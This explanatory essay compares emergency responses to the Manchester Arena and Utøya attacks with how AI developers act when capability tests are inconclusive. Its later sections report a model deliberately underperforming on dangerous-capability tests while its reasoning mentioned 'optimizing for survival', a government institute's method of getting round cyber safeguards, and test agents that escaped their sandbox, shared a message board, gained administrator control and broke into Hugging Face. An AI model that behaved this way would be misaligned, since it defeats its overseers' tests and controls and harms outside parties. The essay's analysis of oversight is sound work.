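In *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel called his service's response to the attack "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". According to the Greater Manchester fire service, a fire commander now goes to the scene automatically. The control rooms share a radio channel, and since 2020 a fire liaison officer has worked beside the police duty officer, though Russel says this is only during office hours. By May 2023 the service had trained crews at all 41 of its stations to respond to such attacks.

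The new procedures have had at least one real test. When police declared Operation Plato in October 2019, fire crews went to the scene and to an agreed meeting point. But this is the fire service's own account, and in 2021 inspectors still had a formal concern about its ability to respond to terrorism. They lifted that concern in September 2022.

The inquiry recommended that specialist crews go forward unless there is evidence against doing so. The mere possibility of a second bomb should not delay them. It also recommended that the services normally follow the judgement of the commander most directly concerned. This would replace three separate vetoes with one decision that the others could overrule for a good reason. If each service correctly judged a safe scene to be safe 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, three vetoes would let a joint rescue go ahead at only 51% of safe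 scenes.

### Norway, 22 July 2011

The Manchester fire service held back people who could have helped, while the police in Norway tried to send officers but took too long to get them to the right place.

Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo. About two hours later he began shooting people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people, 69 of them on the island. The official 22 July Commission (2012) concluded that a faster police operation was realistic and that police could have stopped him earlier.

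The bomb was an attack in its own right. It could also have worked as a feint by drawing the police into Oslo, but it did so only in part. The Oslo police had too few staff to run their operations centre properly and to guard other important buildings quickly, but they still got a large, well-trained and well-equipped force to Utøya. The commission blamed leadership and communication far more than a shortage of officers.

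Utøya was in a different police district, Nordre Buskerud. Telephone calls overwhelmed the district's small operations centre, which was supposed to lead the response. The bomb had not used up that centre's capacity, and a shooting on the island would probably have overwhelmed it on any other day.

Notification failures began before the shooting. PRI's *Norway shooting report* (2012) quotes the commission's chair, Alexandra Bech Gjørv, as saying that someone gave the police information ten minutes after the explosion, and that the national message service "failed seriously". The police had begun work on this alert system after a robbery in 2004, but it did not operate until 2010 and they never tested it systematically. The Norwegian Police Service also concluded in its own evaluation that the system had failed.

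The police had a plan for terrorist attacks that included setting up roadblocks and calling in more officers, so that they could respond faster to another attack, but they did not use it. Roadblocks might have stopped Breivik on his way to the island, although he was dressed as a policeman and could have talked his way through.

Problems with transport and coordination caused further delays. Poor radio coverage contributed to a misunderstanding about where to meet, and most of the anti-terror unit's cars had no electronic maps. Fox News reported that an overloaded boat carrying the unit broke down, and that the only police helicopter stood unused because its crew were on holiday. The defence ministry had removed one possible delay by saying early on that it would grant police requests for help, but the police still had to ask, and they requested military helicopters too late for them to be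 much use.

The hospitals did much better. Oslo's emergency rooms were already full when the bomb went off, but staff followed a detailed plan to clear operating theatres, call in colleagues and alert other hospitals. They prepared for several more attacks. Because the plan settled the routine decisions, managers had time to study the situation and change procedures that could have caused a backlog.

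The commission warned against judging people by what became clear only later, and it did not claim that the police should have predicted the shooting on Utøya. Its criticism of the preparation for a second attack of some kind is stronger, because the police's own plan already provided for one.

After the attacks, the Norwegian government gave the police more resources and improved helicopter readiness. Both were sensible, but the commission considered extra money the easiest improvement and thought changes in leadership and culture should come first.

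### Authority to act in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand to release part of the reserve on certain warnings without further approval. The Oslo hospitals' plan worked this way, and so does the Manchester fire service's rule that a commander goes to every incident. The Manchester inquiry also asked the ambulance service to consider fixed initial responses to major incidents.

Automatic responses use up the reserve on false alarms, including any that an opponent stages. Granting authority in advance is therefore most useful for steps that people can easily reverse.

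In Manchester, fire crews could have had standing permission to drive to a meeting point near the arena, where a commander would decide whether they should enter. This would have shortened the delay without sending anyone into the City Room on an unconfirmed report. Irreversible steps should usually need a second person's agreement.

### One person responsible for the whole picture

Someone also has to combine what everyone knows into a single assessment. Nobody did this in Israel on the night before 7 October 2023, and in Manchester nobody combined the police's knowledge of the City Room with the fire service's reasons for staying away.

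The objection is that one person can become a single point of failure, as Sexton did. Within six minutes of learning about the bomb, he held four command roles. The force had long known that its duty officer would have too much to do. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the force also had three plans for Operation Plato, and that officers disagreed about which one applied.

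The person who tracks the whole incident should have no other command role, and a second person should check that important messages have been sent. Senior commanders told the Manchester Arena Inquiry that checking their subordinates' work was not their job. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, disagreed because such checks could have quickly corrected serious omissions.

A shared written record would also help. The Nottingham Inquiry (2026), which is examining the 2023 killing of three people in the city, heard a recording in which a chief inspector said only that he thought police had declared a major incident. A witness suggested that this might matter less than it seemed, because a major incident does not have to involve Operation Plato. Even so, commanders should not have to rely on memory to know which plan is in force.

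### Dividing the scene

Zones let an organisation commit some of its people without treating the whole scene as equally dangerous, and set a different risk threshold for each group. Armed police can enter when an attack is still likely, protected paramedics can enter when the risk is lower, and other rescuers can wait until it is lower still.

Marking zones on a map can make a guess look like a fact. Attackers move, and crews may stay outside a zone long after the danger has passed. In Manchester, a police commander did not tell the other services that the scene was "warm going cold" until 00:54. If police had zoned the scene at 22:47 and never reviewed the zones, they could have kept rescuers out just as effectively as having no zones.

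The services also have to mean the same thing by each term. The Manchester inquiry recommended common terms for Operation Plato and a different set for other hazardous scenes. This avoids confusing a gunman with, say, a chemical leak, but crews must remember two sets of terms under pressure. Zones are worth having if someone is responsible for redrawing them and tells everyone when they change.

### Orders to hold back that expire

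An order to hold back can continue because nobody has cancelled it. One remedy is a time limit, after which the order lapses unless a commander renews it and gives a reason. The Manchester inquiry recommended training duty officers to review a Plato declaration regularly. An automatic expiry is stricter, because the order would end if officers forgot to review it.

If the fire service's order of 22:40 had expired after 15 minutes, someone would have had to reconsider it at 22:55. By then armed police had checked the City Room, and the police commander and a paramedic were inside. A call to either would have weakened the case for staying at Philips Park. But the call would have needed a reliable line, and the emergency services did not get a dedicated line to the police duty officer until June 2017, the month after the attack.

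One objection to an order that expires is that the danger may outlast it. A busy commander might forget to renew an order holding unprotected crews back, and they would then be sent towards a gunman. Renewal can also become a habit. In 1944 the German high command kept renewing its order to hold divisions near Calais after the evidence had weakened.

A safer version would move crews to the nearest safe entrance when the order lapsed and let the commander there decide whether to send them in. Anyone who wanted to renew the order would have to say what they had learned since the last review, or whom they had tried to ask.

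Alerts also need a set time for review. After his arrest, Breivik claimed that two other cells were planning attacks. The commission found no sign that officials had analysed whether this called for more protection. They gradually accepted that another attack was unlikely. They were right, but nobody had set a time to decide whether the extra protection was still needed.

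## What AI developers do when tests cannot settle the danger

Some AI companies have decided in advance which stronger safeguards they will apply to a model that reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*, much as an emergency service can decide on its first response before an incident. They test new models against these thresholds, but the tests often do not show whether a model has reached one.

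The International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve faster than researchers can study its effects. Measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but anyone who waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, set out one answer in 2024, which he called "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of anyone until the ability appears. The rule relies on measuring what a model can do instead of settling an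 argument about the future, so it works only as well as the measurement.

### How a capability threshold works

A threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the ability to significantly help people who have basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets its "High" level in biology at the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

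No developer can test the danger directly, so they all use substitutes. They ask a model why a laboratory procedure failed and compare its answers with those of working scientists. They also hire experts to spend hours seeking dangerous help from it. OpenAI runs many of these tests on a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The company treats the scores as a lower limit on what the model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more ability.

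Some of the safeguards that follow stop users from getting dangerous help. Others protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without restrictions. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs.

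### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

A developer can set a high threshold for action and apply safeguards only once tests have shown that a model is dangerous, or set a low threshold and apply them unless tests have ruled the danger out.

In an invented example, safeguards cause a loss of 3 units, from extra computing and refusals of harmless requests, but prevent a loss of 60 if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worthwhile if the chance that it does is above 3/60, or 5%. Pausing development would prevent the same loss but give up 40 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40/60, or about 67%. If the chance is 30%, a developer who waits for proof (a chance of at least 90%) before adding safeguards wrongly leaves them out, and one who pauses until the danger is ruled out (a chance below 5%) gives up too much.

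The more a company would have to give up to respond to a warning, the stronger the evidence it should therefore require. The same evidence can justify putting safeguards on a model that the company thinks is probably harmless without justifying a halt to the model's training.

Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's framework sets requirements for models that reach a level, but the company has also applied them to models that might not have reached it. Both approaches resemble maxmin because they give most weight to the worst reasonable estimate.

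The weakness of the low threshold is that once models pass all the easy tests, the tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had reached this point in biology. They passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Every later model then gets the safeguards, which is tolerable while they impose little burden, but if the same rule triggered a pause, the pause might never end.

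### Safeguards against biological misuse

In a *precautionary activation*, a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Four cases between May 2025 and September 2026 show how this has worked.

| Model | Date | Level in question | Company's finding at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, mainly biology | Could not rule out the need | Unclear |
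| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cyber | Could not rule it out | Suggestive |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Critical, cyber | Could not rule it out | OpenAI confirmed it in September |

Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, before it had a model that might need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's decision to put the safeguards on its next leading model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Staff could then practise running the safeguards before a mistake would matter.

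Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several of the substitute tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the model while still evaluating it, and said that such assessments take longer as models get closer to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less and did not come near the threshold. The tests could therefore still distinguish between the two models in May 2025.

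The company put two main protections in place. Separate AI models, called classifiers, screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material, initially only material about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protect Claude's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the secure computers. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, for instance, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

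Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate. It accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, so it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In that respect the step was much easier to reverse than vaccination in 1976. Nine months later the company still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it planned to maintain or improve the safeguards.

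Acting as a precaution also leaves a company's formal position unclear. The 2025 post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier promise. One reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic only treated as if it had, and whether that difference meant the company had not technically broken its promise. The distinction doesn't affect a user whose request a classifier blocks, but it matters for any promise that depends on a formal finding, because a company could delay that finding indefinitely.

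OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and run programs to carry out a task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about failed virology experiments. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. On ten hard questions that mainly required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while its predecessor o3 averaged 1.5.

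Seven experts who used the agent for several hours thought it could help people considerably, especially those with some laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice, but its earlier models had already been close to High, and it argued that small improvements add up. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before. Suppose every release makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed, and tests can detect only differences of 30% or more. No single release would produce a detectable difference, but after five releases the novice would be 61% more likely to succeed.

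OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to flag risky requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Outsiders could not easily check everything OpenAI had committed. A critical review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls for High, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it did.

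In August 2025 OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, still without definitive evidence. It applied the same biology safeguards to new models in 2026. Later evidence has not shown whether either company's first activation was necessary or a false alarm.

### Safeguards against cyberattacks

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. In late 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex was below this level but expected other models to reach it soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the next version did well enough that the company no longer ruled out that it had reached the High level.

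OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that the attackers always needed three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set a minimum score. A model that fell short on any test was probably below the High level, but one that passed all three might still be below it, because the tests were easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. OpenAI therefore called success on the tests "necessary but not sufficient".

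GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It matched its predecessor in competitions to find hidden data by breaking into software, and scored 90%, up from 87%, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. It improved most in the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with its predecessor's 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which is a generous standard. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

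OpenAI added a system that monitored conversations, could send risky requests to a weaker model, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to prove their identity. When OpenAI tested the main monitor on deliberately difficult examples, 37% of its flags on users' requests and 24% of its flags on the model's answers were correct. False alarms may be more or less common on ordinary traffic, but OpenAI acknowledged that they blocked harmless work and could make real attackers harder to find in a long review queue. The control room's crews had the same problem when they answered every alarm.

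The safeguards also let some attacks through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a general method of getting round them in about ten hours, although the method required repeated attempts. Because imperfect safeguards prevent less harm, the danger must be more probable before they are worth applying. In the invented example, safeguards that stop only half the loss are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10%, instead of 5%.

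OpenAI took uncertainty as a reason to apply safeguards to customers' use of the model, but for use by its own staff it took a lack of evidence as enough reason not to require them. It said that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability, but it also had no robust test for it. OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact and thought the results reassuring, though it accepted that such monitoring could not prevent harm.

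The precaution looks reasonable in retrospect. US government testers used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown flaws in real software. The following month, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Neither fact proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model has Critical ability if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical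 cyber capabilities* (2026).

Because Critical requires protection during development, OpenAI had to commit more than it had for the earlier models. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the computers used for testing, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

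On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, for reasons it gives in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some answers in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

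This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, although OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the results. The definition requires success against "many" systems, but the published examples cover only a few, so deciding whether the ability meets the definition depends partly on the company's judgement.

By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had also stopped some training after an incident involving other models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who reached Astra through their own software, a flagged task would simply stop.

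Later evidence settled only one of the four cases, Astra, and that took 25 days. Testers can try a cyberattack on a machine they own and see whether it works, often within hours. To find out whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, researchers would have to watch people work in a laboratory for months, and they could not let anyone complete the real task.

The fact that only one case in four was confirmed does not count against taking precautions. If safeguards are worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger, a developer who applies them at exactly 5% should expect 19 false alarms for every real threat.

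### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best attempt to measure the biological danger directly is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

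The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, one of the models that had led to a precautionary activation. The models ran without safety classifiers, which were Claude Opus 4's main safeguard. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily produce that difference. In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

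Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

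The result is weak evidence of safety because the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without AI to complete the core tasks. At the much lower rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or had no effect. A trial like this finds no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds and 95% of the time if it has no effect, so learning only that it found none should lower the observer's estimated chance of a doubling from 50% to 40%. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling, for which the same calculation lowers the chance from 50% to 22%.

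The study is also weak evidence of danger. Its pooled estimate does not rule out zero improvement, and the researchers left out hard parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. AI models do well on written biology tests, but they gave these novices limited practical help. Participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

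The trial is even less conclusive about later models, which may make fewer such errors. People may also become better at using them; in the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They published it in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began, when companies had released several newer models. Anthropic, which supported the trial, called the results ambiguous partly for this reason. Waiting for evidence has little option value if people no longer use the model that was tested.

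A larger trial would narrow the interval, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as a meaningful improvement for a novice. Even if the true figure were known to be exactly 1.4, companies could reasonably disagree about whether that was significant help.

### When a model may recognise the test

Reassuring results are less convincing if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Apollo Research examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found little deceptive behaviour overall, so the sandbagging is a reason for caution about the tests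 but not evidence that the model was hiding a major ability.

Sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose, weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a capable model passes a test for it 95% of the time and an incapable one 5%. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%, and a developer with a 5% threshold can leave out the safeguards. Now suppose a capable model would fail on purpose one time in five. The chance after a failure is then almost 10%, and the developer should apply the safeguards. A pass still raises the chance to 87%, compared with 89% without sandbagging.

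When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to do a task as a success at that task, which removes one source of false reassurance. This does not help if the model gives a wrong answer on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to guarantee that the company can always show its models are safe from sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Past error rates become a poor guide once a model can adapt to its tests, as they do when an attacker uses feints. A developer can respond by making tests look more like ordinary use, or by giving more weight to safeguards that work whatever the model can do.

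### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

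The main reason Anthropic gave was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It added three reasons from experience. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. Government had moved slowly and become more interested in competition. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

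The ambiguity supports only part of this change. Anthropic had already applied safeguards as a precaution when results were ambiguous, and could have continued to do so. Ambiguity makes it harder to justify a pause, which gives up far more than safeguards do, and harder to convince a rival or a government.

The argument about rivals is stronger, as the earlier example shows. A pause that gives up 40 units and prevents a loss of 60 is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 67%. If other companies would carry on and cause most of the same harm, the pause might prevent a loss of only 15, and it would not be worthwhile even if danger were certain. Ordinary safeguards, which give up 3 units, would still be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above 20%. On these figures, a company should keep its safeguards and drop an unconditional promise to pause.

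But the figure of 15 is based on the assumption that rivals do not respond. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which Anthropic counts as a success. If a pledge to pause also influenced others, it would prevent more harm than the calculation shows. Nobody knows how strong that influence would have been, because no company had reached the point of an open-ended pause.

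Karnofsky defended Anthropic's new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it would be painful, and a company that can withdraw the promise before then is not really bound by it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

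That is a fair answer to anyone who accuses the company of breaking its word, but it is less help to outsiders who relied on the pledge to predict what Anthropic would do. They also have to keep track of a policy that changes often. Version 3.4 of 8 July, the latest in Anthropic's changelog, was the fourth revision in less than five months.

The new policy still keeps some pressure on Anthropic, which must publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must also report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same. These are more believable than unconditional promises that few people expected a company to keep, provided that outsiders can tell when the condition is met.

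For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, which again puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. The company accepts that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and says that third parties should probably decide. The new policy requires outside experts to review the risk reports in certain circumstances, but in February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its current models required such a review.

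## How AI developers responded to incidents and rivals in 2026

Developers decide when to run capability tests, but an incident can begin without their knowledge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks to measure their ability, and they inferred that the site might hold material that would help them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an experimental model that it had never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

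### From first sign to commitment

On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and learned that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed on 4 July. After a second alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with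 tighter restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the open internet again the next day.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. It announced the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement, still without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (The timeline by Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

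A third alert came on 19 July. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

| Delay | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
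| First sign seen by staff to first protective step | About 26 May | 5 July | 40 days |
| First alert to stopping the evaluation | 27 June | 19 July | 22 days |
| Start of the attack to recognition by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Start of the attack to OpenAI's public disclosure | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Recognition to halting the research model entirely | 20 July | 25 July | 5 days |
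| Access to the Australian Medicare portal to telling the government | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |

On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI could therefore act quickly once its staff considered a sign serious. Most of the delay came from earlier signs that they had not considered serious enough.

The longest delay in the table concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents accessed its online portal on 18 June, and the Australian government heard about it twelve weeks later. Those dates do not show whether the developer was slow to notice the access, which better monitoring would help with, or slow to report it, which a legal deadline would help with. A deadline is most valuable when the victim has noticed nothing. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its attackers and could defend itself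 before OpenAI called.

### Why the early signs led to so little

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. The alert of 27 June was hard to interpret because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce hacking. Suppose one evaluation in 500 leads to an attack on an outsider, and an alert like this is five times as likely in such a run as in a harmless one. The alert raises the chance of an attack to only about 1%, so the on-call staff would be right to think the run was almost certainly harmless.

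Staff could still be wrong to let the evaluation continue. Stopping it loses little because they can restart it. If stopping loses 1 unit and an attack on another company would lose 200, the action threshold is 0.5%, half the probability after the alert.

OpenAI also had better evidence than the alert alone, but different people held it. One team had seen the unauthorised internet access in May, and the responders had learned about the message board in June. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. As in Manchester, nobody put these facts together. Anyone who had would have known that the agents were cooperating and that some had already found a way out.

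The repair of 5 July was too narrow because it closed the routes that the agents had used but left their tasks and persistence unchanged. On 6 July agents tried to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store and failed. The failures suggested that the repair worked, but the attempts were also a sign that agents were still trying to get out. OpenAI may have found the records of these attempts only later. It would have been safer to require an explanation of why the agents had tried to get out, as well as proof that the old routes were closed, before restarting the evaluations.

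OpenAI has since begun building a system that will automatically end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not answer quickly. The fail-safe rule for bombers likewise made stopping the default. The system would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the staff answered and let the run continue. OpenAI also plans to define in advance which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause a run, which is more relevant to that decision.

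OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it made that judgement when it already knew what to look for.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decisions of 27 June and 5 July fall outside that week, so the public depends on OpenAI to explain them.

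### What the companies held back

OpenAI's first response was limited to the systems involved. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Staff must review each workload of this kind before it can restart.

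OpenAI's later pauses were much broader. In August it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, according to Business Standard, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

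Anthropic also had incidents. In late August it said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases that the company considered much less severe. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

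On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was putting off pre-training (the first stage of building a model) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that these models required better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it could then provide. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

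| Developer and month | What it held back | What came before | When the measure could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | One research model and one evaluation | Attack on Hugging Face | After review of each workload |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Attack on Hugging Face | After two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Incidents in its own evaluations | After several weeks |
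| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access | When confident of further safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No particular incident, by its own account | In January, if satisfied with progress |

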